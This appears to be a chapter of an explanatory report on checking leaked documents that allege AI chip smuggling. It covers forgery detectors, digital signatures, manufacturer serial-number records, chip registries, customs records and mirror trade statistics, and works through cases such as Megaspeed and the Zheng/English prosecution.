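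Training detectors on documents helped. One that Fu and colleagues trained this way averaged 85.3%, but it scored only 50.0% on electronic documents edited with Google's Nano Banana 2.

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on a set of images from GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI generator, whereas the document-trained detector reached 83.9% on documents from the same generator. Because the two tests used different images, they don't show how much of the gap comes from a better detector and how much from documents being harder to classify. Detectors can clearly improve, but their accuracy may fall again when the next generator is released.

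The closest evidence on printing and rescanning comes from tests of simpler damage. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detection methods on 20,000 images of screens and paper documents, half of them fake. The best method caught 76.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.5% of the genuine images. Compression, added noise and the wavy patterns that appear in photographs of screens brought detectors' accuracy closer to chance. A leaked document may have been photocopied, photographed with a phone and sent through a messaging app before a journalist sees it, so laboratory results on clean files probably overstate how well detectors would work on it.

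An issuer can also add an invisible watermark before sending a document, which lets software look for later changes. In a test on 100 document images, *VeriOrigin* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.955 out of 1 for locating altered fields in clean files, but performance dropped sharply after JPEG compression. The method can't check an old invoice that the issuer never marked.

### What a flag is worth

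Suppose a customs office screens 1,000 documents, 10 of them forged, with a detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine documents. It will flag 9 of the forgeries and about 50 of the 990 genuine documents, so only about 15% of the flagged documents will be forgeries.

The flags are still useful, because checking 59 documents by hand is much easier than checking 1,000. But anyone who called a flagged document a forgery would be wrong about five times out of six. With the error rates of the best *TextFake* method, the office would flag about 8 forgeries and 173 genuine documents.

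The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common forgeries are. If half of the documents were forgeries, about 95% of the first detector's flags would be correct. Nobody knows what share of leaked procurement papers are forgeries, so nobody can turn a detector's score into a reliable probability that a particular paper is forged.

Long dossiers are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine pages and its mistakes are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one page in a genuine 40-page dossier. In practice the mistakes may cluster, because one bad scanner can affect every page. Even so, an accused government could run a genuine dossier through such a detector and truthfully announce that the software had found signs of forgery.

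### Metadata, fonts, stamps, signatures and ink

A forensic examiner can learn much more from an original than from a copy:

| Feature | What an original can show | What usually survives in a scan |
|---|---|---|
| File metadata | The software used, and when someone created or changed the file | Details of the scan |
| Fonts | A typeface that did not exist on the stated date, or one odd character | Letter shapes, if the scan is sharp |
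| Stamps | Design, ink, and whether the stamp lies over or under the text | Design and wording |
| Signatures | Pen pressure and the order of strokes | The outline |
| Ink and paper | Chemical make-up, watermarks and marks left by a printer | Very little |

Each feature can mislead. In 2017 Pakistani investigators questioned trust deeds dated February 2006 because they used Calibri, a typeface that Microsoft released commercially in 2007. Test versions had circulated earlier, so the font made the date doubtful but not impossible. Two identical signatures suggest copying, because people never sign exactly the same way twice, but many offices routinely paste a stored signature onto their invoices.

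Metadata is most informative when the examiner knows what the issuer's files normally look like. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a system that learns each issuer's usual software, fonts and pattern of revisions, then looks for files that differ. One of the two invented issuers in its test adds a revision whenever it signs a file, so an examiner who treated every revision as tampering would wrongly reject its genuine documents. Because both issuers are invented, the test can't show how often real companies change their software or templates.

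*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found that image generators could copy the look of identity documents but not their materials, printing or security features. A forger can keep these features from being examined by sending only a photograph, but an honest informant who can't safely carry the original out of the building may do the same. Refusing to hand over the original is therefore only weak evidence of forgery. Missing metadata is also weak evidence, since messaging apps often remove it and journalists may do so to protect a source.

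### Digital signatures and electronic bills of lading

A digital signature protects the file itself, unlike an image of a handwritten signature. The signer's software reduces the file to a short code that changes if even one character is altered, then signs that code with a secret key. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A certificate, usually issued by a specialist company, links the public key to a named organisation.

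A valid digital signature shows that someone with access to the organisation's key, possibly a thief or a dishonest employee, signed that exact file. An independent timestamp can show that the file existed by a certain date, which would stop a forger from backdating it. But a printout or scan does not carry a digital signature that anyone can check, and a missing signature is suspicious only if the issuer normally signs everything.

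Tan and colleagues recommend Content Credentials, a similar system that attaches a signed record of a file's origin and later edits. The record could show that a real camera took a photograph of an invoice, but the invoice itself could still be false.

Bills of lading need more than a signature because, in many sales, whoever holds the paper can claim the goods. An electronic file is easy to copy, so two people might each say that they hold the original. In 2017 the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted the Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records to deal with this. It is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, an electronic record can replace a paper one if it contains the required information and a reliable method:

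- identifies that record as the authoritative one;
- makes it possible to control the record from its creation until it stops having effect; and
- keeps its contents complete and unaltered, apart from authorised changes.

Under the model law, exclusive control of the record replaces physical possession of the paper, and the method used to establish control must also identify who has it. Investigators could therefore learn who issued a bill and who controlled it later, if the system's operator gave them its records. The law matters less for air waybills, which normally name a recipient and are not transferred between holders, and the Gatekeeper shipments went mostly by air.

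None of this shows whether the description of the goods is true. Bills of lading often include the words "said to contain" because the carrier has only the sender's word for what is inside. If the alleged smugglers in New York had digitally signed their export papers, the signatures would have been valid even though the boxes declared as adapters held Nvidia chips.

### Better documents or more of them

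AI has measurably improved individual forgeries. It can change a number for about a cent, well enough to defeat detectors that worked on older edits. The newest generators can produce whole images that most people can't tell from photographs. These experiments do not show how often such documents fool customs officers or intelligence analysts.

The evidence on sets of documents is weaker. The agents in the loan experiment produced packages of more than 40 files, but 101 of the 132 files that people reviewed were inconsistent, either internally or with another file. The researchers knew about these mismatches and left them in, so the result does not show the limit of what AI can do. A careful forger with current tools could probably keep names, dates and quantities consistent across a much larger set. These studies did not measure whether a fully consistent set would convince reviewers.

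If that expectation is right, volume and detail will become weaker evidence that a dossier is genuine. Iraq's rocket records were persuasive partly because faking them would have taken so much work. A language model can quickly write minutes of imaginary meetings, including disagreements between participants.

AI does not give a forger access to an airline's database or a bank's ledger. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends checking a payment screenshot against the accounts, a contract against the signed original, and an official notice with the institution that supposedly issued it.

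## Checking a trail against manufacturers' records

The companies to ask about an invoice for AI servers are those that made and sold the machines, and there are usually at least two. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' parts and supply the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers, according to Huang's Senate testimony in Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). Each company knows about its own sale but often very little about the next one.

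| Company | What it normally has on file | Where its knowledge tends to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | Serial numbers of chips and baseboards, the direct buyer, and faulty parts sent back | The server maker, unless it vetted or supports the end user |
| Server maker, such as Super Micro or Dell | Serial numbers of the server and its parts, the order, the delivery address, warranty claims and repairs | The delivery address |
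| Distributor or reseller | The customer's order and payment, and where it sent the goods | The next resale |

Manufacturers keep these records to bill customers and honour warranties, so they show who bought a machine but are much less useful for establishing where it is now. Manufacturers rarely discuss a customer's order with journalists, but investigators can demand the records. Gioino reports that US Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its sales records on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, the month before Nvidia stopped selling to it.

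A server and the chips inside it have different serial numbers, and the server maker's build record connects them. If an investigator asks Nvidia about a serial number that Super Micro issued, Nvidia may truthfully answer that it has no record of it. Repairs complicate the match, because a replacement board has a different serial number from the one in the build record.

Warranty claims and support requests can help show where a server went after it was sold. A repair request from an engineer in Shenzhen for a server recorded as sold to Malaysia would be a good lead, though the engineer might be a contractor looking after a machine that never left Malaysia. The absence of such requests is only weak evidence against diversion, because owners can get repairs without contacting the manufacturer. In July 2025, Reuters described a small industry in Shenzhen that repairs banned Nvidia chips.

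### Five possible answers to one serial number

A leaked invoice might show a distributor in Singapore billing a trading company for 16 AI servers, each with its own serial number. A covering note claims the trading company was buying for a foreign government. An investigator reads the first serial number to the server maker.

The maker may reply that it never issued that serial number. The invoice is then wrong about this machine, perhaps because of a typing error, especially if a number one character away belongs to a server the same distributor bought. If the maker issued none of the 16 numbers, somebody probably made them up. A smuggler could have done this to stop investigators from tracing the real machines, so invented numbers don't clear the government.

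The serial number may also belong to another product, such as a storage server, or to an AI server built after the invoice date. A later build date is more damaging because the distributor could not have known the number on the invoice date. Someone must have backdated the invoice or added the number afterwards. A mismatch in the model is easier to explain innocently, since refurbishers sometimes put new boards into old cases.

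Suppose instead that the maker sold the server to a university in Germany. A forger may have copied the serial number from a photograph or a second-hand listing, or the university may have resold the machine. The investigator can ask the university to switch the server on and read the serial number stored inside it. If the machine is there and has never left, the invoice is false about that server. If it has gone, the invoice becomes more credible and the university needs to explain where the server went. A maker's record naming a different buyer is often the most useful answer, because it gives the investigator somewhere to look for the hardware.

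If the maker's and distributor's files both show a sale to the trading company, the purchase was almost certainly real, but the files do not show that the servers went to the government named in the note. Anyone with the genuine invoice could have written that note, and the trading company could have been buying for somebody else. Lenovo's files would have confirmed its sale to Hsu in the same way.

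In the last case, the maker sold the server to the distributor, which sold it to a company that has since closed, and the record ends there. This neither supports nor weakens the accusation, because the records of servers resold legitimately can end the same way.

The investigator should ask about all 16 numbers. In a genuine delivery, most should trace to the same order and a few shipping dates, whereas numbers collected from photographs would probably have unrelated histories. A forger with a real packing list would pass this test, and anyone with access to a warehouse, a customer's files or the manufacturer's systems could easily copy genuine numbers in bulk.

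### A $170 million order that delivered nothing

The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, the three partners accused of inventing Thai buyers, shows that an order can generate extensive authentic paperwork even if the servers never move. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English claimed to represent a Thai company in October 2023 and ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, including 600 with a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certification that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 paid more than $20 million towards the order.

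Then English asked the hardware company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion of its compliance review. The company replied that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in, and pointed out that Zheng's business was in China. In early February, the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reported that the hardware company put the order on hold and refunded the deposit. It identified the two unnamed companies as probably Super Micro and Nvidia. In April, English tried again with a second Thai company and another 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

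Someone who leaked only the authentic purchase order, signed certification and record of the $20 million payment could make a persuasive case that 750 servers had gone to Thailand or China. A dishonest leaker would leave out the hardware company's shipping file, which would show that no servers had left, and the bank's record of the refund.

The published figures for the order do not agree at first sight. CRN, which obtained a copy of the charging document, described a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 for 232 servers at $61,788,560, while the Justice Department gives 750 servers and about $170 million. A little arithmetic makes them easier to reconcile:

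- The 232 servers cost exactly $266,330 each, so the purchase order probably covers one model at one price.
- At that price, the 600 servers with controlled chips would cost about $159.8 million.
- That leaves about $10.2 million for the other 150 servers, or roughly $68,000 each, which is plausible for machines without those chips.

The December document could therefore be a first instalment of the October order or a reduced version of it. The deposit of just over $20 million is about a third of the smaller sum and an eighth of the larger one, either of which is plausible. Neither account explains how the two orders fit together, so an analyst should not add them up and report 982 servers.

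CRN wrote that English asked for 500 H100 chips in the second attempt, but the Justice Department wrote that the request was for 500 servers containing a controlled chip. The server model on the December purchase order holds eight chips, so if English wanted the same model again, the request was for 4,000 chips, eight times CRN's figure. The Justice Department's figure is better to use because it comes from the office bringing the case.

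Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its due diligence works, and that the three "did not receive GPUs from us". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips Nvidia sells for AI.) The check stopped this sale, though the accused had made this easier by copying a China-based partner into the correspondence. Failing to verify a buyer is also weaker evidence than showing that the buyer is fake, because a small, honest Thai company might not have answered either.

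The investigation began in early 2024 with an anonymous email to BIS that included screenshots of messages between English, Zheng and others. A forger could easily have made such screenshots. But the hardware company had its own copies of its correspondence with English, and in February 2026 border officers detained Kelly's phone, which contained a group chat about getting the chips to China through Thailand. The charges have not been proven.

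### Comparing an alleged quantity with total sales

An accusation that includes no serial numbers may still give a quantity, which an analyst can compare with Nvidia's total sales of that model in that period. At a conference in Washington in October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold about 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and had so far shipped 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Each Blackwell package contains two large pieces of silicon and Huang counted both, so the 6 million are about 3 million packages, the unit used on most invoices.

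Suppose a dossier alleges that a state had secretly acquired a million H100s and H200s by that date. That would be a quarter of all Hopper sales, and would have cost $23 billion at about $23,000 a chip, the price in Hsu's orders. Earlier in 2025 Huang had said that the four largest American cloud companies together bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024. A secret buyer nearly that large would have left large gaps in other customers' deliveries, so the claim would need very strong evidence.

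Global totals can expose an absurdly large claim, but they can't show whether a state obtained 50,000 chips. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers. At $500,000 for a server with eight chips, roughly the US price of a B300 machine, that would be about 74,000 chips. At the $281,000 that Lui allegedly paid in early 2024, it would be about 131,000. Either number is only 1 to 2 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips, although Grunewald describes Megaspeed as one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia.

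The totals must also cover the right dates. Huang's Hopper figure of 4 million is from before BIS began licensing H200s for China in 2026, so the 600,000 reported in Hong Kong in November should not be treated as part of it. Dates can also expose a forgery directly. Nvidia announced that the H200 would reach customers from the second quarter of 2024, so a receipt for a pallet delivered that January would be very hard to explain.

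A sales total for one region or customer would test a trail much more precisely than a global total. McGuire (2026) argues in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that investigators need to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre. No such count is public, and McGuire writes that Huang could not or would not give one to Congress.

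### Resale, insiders and the seller's own interest

The Megaspeed case also shows how a manufacturer can lose track of a customer after cutting it off. Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. If an investigator had asked Nvidia for its sales to Megaspeed after June, Nvidia might have truthfully reported none.

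The earlier sales show a different weakness in sales records, which can name a customer accurately without showing who controls it. Citing The New York Times, McGuire reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore company. Three weeks before the transfer, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules to block sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. McGuire is concerned that the Singapore customer was really a Chinese shell company.

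A matching serial number doesn't help if someone has moved the sticker, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, or if an insider has approved a false buyer, as prosecutors in Taiwan allege an Nvidia manager did. An insider could also give a forger genuine numbers or change the delivery address in the manufacturer's own system. Backups and the carrier's file would help expose a changed address, but only if someone outside the sales team compared them.

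The manufacturer also has a financial interest in the answer. Grunewald writes that Huang spent years insisting there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling while lobbying to sell more chips to China. Nvidia could face penalties and tighter rules if it admitted that chips had been diverted, which is a reason to seek outside confirmation of anything it says about Megaspeed, one of its customers.

A decision that costs a manufacturer money, such as blocking a customer that was buying billions of dollars' worth of servers, is more useful to an investigator than a general denial. The underlying shipping file is more useful than either, because many people created it before anyone had accused the company of anything.

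Huang's explanations of the Megaspeed decision show why investigators should ask for the file. A House committee's Republican majority wrote that on 1 December 2026 he could not recall or did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, or how many chips it had sold there. Two days later he gave the Senate a reason: during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He may simply have refreshed his memory in between. An inspection report from June 2025 would establish what Nvidia's staff saw, and possibly which serial numbers they could not check.

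### DeepSeek and the "phantom datacenters"

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. The site's sources said that buyers installed servers in data centres in countries where the servers were legal, waited for them to pass inspection, then took them apart and sent the pieces to China.

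Nvidia replied that it had seen no substantiation and received no tips of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and its partners. It called such smuggling "farfetched" but said it pursued any tip. It did not say whether it had accounted for the Blackwells it had shipped to the region. To rule out the scheme, Nvidia would have needed to find the machines again after the inspections, because a lack of tips does not prove that no smuggling occurred.

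The idea of deceiving inspectors soon looked less far-fetched. US prosecutors allege that later the same month, brokers prepared dummy Super Micro servers for a Commerce Department visit. Those allegations concern a different buyer and do not show that DeepSeek had smuggled chips.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. This supports the report from December, but the official was anonymous and would not say how the government knew, so outsiders can't tell whether the claim is independent of what The Information heard. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. If so, the absence of such signs would not show whether DeepSeek had used them, and treating it as confirmation would repeat the mistake over Iraq's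 aluminium tubes.

Serial numbers could help verify the claim. If investigators photographed a display of the serial numbers stored in chips running in Inner Mongolia, Nvidia could look up which server maker had bought them, and that company could name the data centre they were meant for. Without serial numbers, Nvidia couldn't tell which of its millions of Blackwell chips were involved. Even a complete match would show only that DeepSeek, a private company, had the chips.

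### What Nvidia told Congress about tracing

By December 2026 Nvidia had changed its position on smuggling in general. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang repeated his admission about smuggling at the public Senate hearing. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Neither statement confirms the DeepSeek claim.

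Huang also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia introduced in 2025 that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool, and that it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the programme as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

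Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, equivalent to about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025. Nvidia has shipped many more since. A dated record of where a covered chip was running could contradict an invoice that places it elsewhere, but the other chips have no such record to check.

While the tool was voluntary, smugglers had no reason to use it, so the chips it covered were probably among the least likely to go missing. Making it compulsory for rental companies should change this, because someone would at least ask why a chip had stopped reporting, though the reason might be a power cut or a repair. The announced requirement also leaves out businesses that buy servers for their own use, and a smuggler could pose as one.

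### How a chip registry would work

A chip registry is a proposed official list of AI chips that gives each one's unique identifier, owner and location. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed combining one with random inspections in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues discussed an international version, in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. A system that used both ideas would work roughly like this:

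1. The manufacturer enters each chip's identifier and first buyer.
2. Whoever sells or transfers the chip later reports the new owner.
3. The owner keeps the location up to date and reports chips that break.
4. Inspectors pick entries at random and ask the owner to produce the chips.

Yonadav Shavit made a related proposal in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on how states could verify each other's compliance with rules on training large AI models. Such rules would fail if a country could secretly stockpile chips, so Shavit's scheme also depends on knowing who owns them.

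The random inspections matter because a smuggler could leave an old entry in place after selling the chip. The samples need not be very large. If a company has registered 1,000 servers and 50 are missing, inspectors who choose 60 at random have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing machines. If only one is missing, the chance is 6 per cent. Inspections would therefore usually detect diversion on the scale that matters to a government, but would rarely settle a dispute over a single crate.

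A registry would help an investigator check a suspect invoice by recording resales that manufacturers don't see. The investigator could look up the 16 serial numbers from the Singapore invoice and find each server's latest reported owner, even if the first distributor had closed. If two companies in different countries claimed the same number, the conflict would show up immediately. Because each entry would be dated, a forger could not easily insert a transfer from 2025 into a registry that had recorded something else at the time.

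Sastry, Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips", and warn that badly designed controls on computing power could harm privacy and concentrate power. Millions of chips are already in use, many of them resold, and their current owners would have to register them voluntarily or under threat of penalties. If a registry check found no diversion, an accuser could still claim that the state had bought only unregistered chips.

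A dishonest seller could enter a false transfer in the registry, naming as the buyer a Chinese state laboratory that had never heard of the deal. The entry would then look like official evidence against China. Requiring the buyer to confirm each transfer would prevent some of this, but a shell company with a similar name could confirm it instead, so inspectors would still need to check the chip itself. Location-reporting features built into chips could provide another record.

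Who runs the registry would matter most in a dispute between states. If BIS kept the only copy, it would be independent of a forger in Singapore but not of the US government, and Beijing would have little reason to accept it as evidence in an American accusation. An international registry would be more persuasive, but companies would have to reveal their customers and governments would have to reveal how much computing power they have. Each participating government could partly solve this by holding a dated, encrypted copy. Nobody could then rewrite an old entry without creating a mismatch with the other copies, and the owners' details could stay hidden until a dispute required opening them.

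## Checking a trail against customs and trade data

Manufacturers' records usually stop at a delivery address. If that address is abroad, customs offices and carriers also made their own records of the machines crossing the border. An investigator can look up one shipment in those records, or compare whole countries' trade figures for signs of missing goods. Looking up the shipment gives much better evidence, but few people have access to the records.

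### Looking up one shipment

Suppose a leaked file contains an export declaration for 16 AI servers, worth $4.5 million, that were allegedly flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in January 2026. According to an accompanying note, the servers then went to a Chinese state laboratory.

American exporters file these declarations in the Automated Export System, which US Customs and Border Protection runs. When the system accepts a filing, it returns a transaction number consisting of the letter X, the date of acceptance and six more digits. A number with a March date on papers for a January flight would therefore need explaining. A forger who knows the format can avoid that mistake, so somebody with access to the system still has to check whether the filing under that number covers these servers.

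An air waybill number also includes a check digit. The number starts with three digits that identify the airline, followed by seven more digits and the check digit, which should equal the remainder when the seven-digit number is divided by seven. For 1234567 the remainder is 5, so the full serial is 12345675. Someone who makes up the last digit at random has a one in ten chance of getting it right.

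The investigator then asks the airline for its copy of the waybill and Malaysian customs for the import declaration, and compares them with the export declaration:

| Field | How closely the records should agree | Innocent reasons for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Waybill number | Exactly | A typing error, or one record gives the freight agent's number |
| Boxes and gross weight | Almost exactly | Rounding, repacking, or a shipment split between flights |
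| Description and tariff code | Same kind of goods, and the same first six digits | Two customs brokers chose different codes |
| Value | Slightly higher on the import side | Freight, insurance and exchange rates |
| Seller and buyer | Same companies | A freight agent appears in place of one of them |
| Dates | A few days apart | Delays, or storage before customs clearance |

Freight agents cause many of the differences in names. An agent often combines several customers' goods under one master waybill, which lists the agent as the sender, and issues each customer a separate house waybill. The airline may therefore have carried an exporter's crates but have no record of the exporter, so the investigator needs to ask the agent as well.

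Weight is a useful check because it does not depend on how the goods are described. A server with eight AI chips typically weighs well over 100 kilograms, so 16 such servers should weigh about two tonnes or more with packaging. If the airline recorded 300 kilograms, the shipment was not 16 servers.

If all three records agree, 16 servers almost certainly reached Malaysia. The records don't cover the laboratory in the note, so to test that part, the investigator would need Malaysia's later export records and some evidence of where the servers are now.

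Some trails begin with a sale inside the United States, which produces no export declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. If the chips later left the country, the declaration would list the exporter, which might not be the company on the original invoice.

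### Who may see the records

Section 301(g) of Title 13 of the US Code exempts export declarations from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that withholding them would be against the national interest. Federal investigators can use the declarations, and prosecutors can describe them in court, as they did in the Gatekeeper case. A journalist can ask the exporter for a copy, but an exporter with something to hide will probably refuse.

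The secrecy also helps in checking where a document came from. Only the exporter, its agents and the US government would normally have a genuine declaration, so a leaked one must have come, directly or indirectly, from one of them. A source who cannot explain which of them it came from deserves more suspicion.

Records of sea cargo are more open. US customs releases much of the data in ships' manifests, which list a vessel's cargo, and commercial services resell it. Companies can ask customs to withhold their names, however. The release excludes air cargo, and the Gatekeeper network mostly shipped by air. Many airlines have public tracking pages where anyone with a waybill number can see a shipment's route and often the number of boxes and their weight. Airlines remove shipments from these pages after a while, so a journalist who receives a waybill should check it that day and save the result.

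Customs services check documents for one another under mutual assistance agreements, and the United States has dozens of these. Under a typical agreement, one service can ask the other whether a document is authentic and whether the goods lawfully entered or left its territory. The other can refuse if answering would harm its security or other essential interests. China could refuse an American request on those grounds whether or not it had the servers, so a refusal would be weak evidence that it did.

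Transit countries' records have limits too. *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, states that the country's customs service helps foreign investigators where appropriate and "to the extent our law permits", but that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Singapore could therefore truthfully report no violation on file for a shipment that broke American rules. However, a false declaration can be an offence under Singapore's own law on strategic goods.

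Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that the Malaysian trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the aim was to ensure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship". In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. A lawful onward shipment should now have both a permit and a customs entry, while a smuggled one would probably have neither.

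### No entry, and a matching entry

If Malaysian customs finds no import of 16 servers, the leaked declaration may be a forgery, but the missing record cannot clear the accused. The servers may have arrived under another description, like the Gatekeeper goods declared as "adapters". *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, cites Chinese chip sellers who told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys. The servers may also have changed planes without formally entering Malaysia.

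A matching entry is much stronger evidence than a missing one, because an outsider cannot easily add a shipment to an airline's files and two countries' customs systems afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that false descriptions would hide 60 out of 100 real diversions from a search, and that a search would find an apparent match for only one out of 100 invented shipments. An investigator who starts at even odds should then put the chance that the shipment was real at about 38 per cent after finding no match, and at about 98 per cent after finding one.

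That second figure applies only if the forger has not seen a genuine record. A forger who copies a real waybill and attaches a false story about the buyer will produce a match every time, but the match won't be evidence for the story.

A failed search is more informative if it covered more than the word "server". Investigators can also look for shipments with the same weight, delivery address, telephone number or freight agent within a few days of the alleged flight. Two tonnes of goods declared as toys and valued at $4.5 million would stand out, although a smuggler who lies about the goods will probably lie about the value too. Officers sometimes find the goods before they leave, as with the 56 servers that Taiwanese officials stopped at the border, and investigators can then examine the hardware as well as the papers.

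### Mirror statistics

When individual records are out of reach, analysts often turn to published trade figures. Mirror statistics compare one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports of the same goods:

Mirror gap = partner's reported imports − own reported exports

Singapore and Malaysia show how large an ordinary gap can be. Singapore's reported exports to Malaysia in 2023 came to about $44 billion, according to TrendEconomy's *Merchandise Exports by Country (HS)*. Malaysia reported $31.5 billion of imports from Singapore that year, according to the World Bank. These figures cover all goods:

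$31.5 billion − $44 billion = −$12.5 billion

Malaysia's figure is 28 per cent lower than Singapore's. Both figures cover everything from fuel to food and can differ for several ordinary reasons. The gap equals the value of about 44,000 servers at the $281,000 that Lui allegedly paid for each, but it does not show that 44,000 servers went missing.

Freight costs do not explain the difference. Countries usually value exports at the port of departure and imports on arrival, with freight and insurance added, so the import figure should be slightly higher. If those costs added 5 per cent, Malaysia would have reported about $46.2 billion, and the unexplained difference would grow to $14.7 billion.

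Re-exports are a much better explanation. Singapore handles large quantities of goods made elsewhere. When a machine passes through Singapore on its way to Malaysia, Singapore may record an export to Malaysia, while Malaysia records an import from China, where the machine was made. Both entries follow normal practice. An AI server assembled in Taiwan and sold through Singapore could produce the same mismatch.

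International databases built on United Nations figures put most of Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified) and do not list Taiwan by name. Malaysia reported $18.4 billion of imports from that category in 2023. An analyst looking for Taiwanese servers who searched for "Taiwan" would find nothing and might mistakenly think that a large trade had disappeared.

The lag between export and import makes little difference to annual totals but can distort monthly ones. If a server leaves on 30 April and clears customs on 3 May, the exporting country counts it in April and the importing country in May. A server held in a bonded warehouse may not appear as an import until much later.

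Product codes cause the most trouble when checking AI chips against trade data. Customs services classify goods under the Harmonized System, an international list of codes whose first six digits are the same everywhere. As TrendForce (2025) explained, Nvidia classifies AI servers under 8471.50, but Taiwan's trade agency publishes figures only for the whole of heading 8471, which also includes cheap laptops. Accelerators and graphics cards usually fall under 8473.30, as computer parts. If someone in Malaysia takes a server apart and exports the boards, the import and the export can have different codes even when both declarations are accurate.

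Narrowing the comparison to processors removes some noise but may also exclude servers. Trading Economics' *Singapore Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to Malaysia* gives $10.09 billion for integrated circuits and similar parts in 2024. An analyst would subtract this figure from Malaysia's reported imports of the same goods from Singapore that year to calculate a gap. Neither figure would include a complete AI server, because customs classifies it as a computer.

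Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported that Malaysia had imported $2.74 billion of GPUs in April 2025. The figure came from Taiwan's trade agency and measured Taiwan's reported exports to Malaysia. Nobody had yet compared it with Malaysia's own records. The agency publishes totals only for whole tariff headings, so the figure probably included other computer equipment as well.

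The rise was real and deserved investigation. TrendForce noted that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia began rising after the United States restricted AI chip sales to China. But Malaysia was also building many data centres at the time, which would produce the same rise. Even if all $2.74 billion of the exports were AI servers, the trade data would show only that the servers had gone to Malaysia.

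Mirror statistics are also too coarse to check most dossiers. An order like Lui's 27 servers, at $7.6 million, would be about 0.3 per cent of that month's total. Even a much larger diversion can leave no gap between Taiwan's exports and Malaysia's imports if the servers enter Malaysia openly and then leave under a false description.

Comparing one company's imports with its stock gives investigators a much better lead than a national gap does, because they can ask the company to account for particular machines. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Nvidia cut off, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the roughly 50,000 others could have been in storage, in transit or lawfully resold, and the two counts may not use the same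 unit.

### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

A company's accounts can be mistaken for trade data, but they may not show where its goods were shipped. In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, a country of about six million people. Many people online took this as proof of a huge smuggling route.

The figure showed only where customers received their bills. International companies often have one office handle invoices for purchases worldwide. According to the *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, checks found that less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that quarter came from goods physically shipped to Singapore. Nvidia's quarterly filing, reproduced by CapEdge, also described shipments to Singapore as "insignificant".

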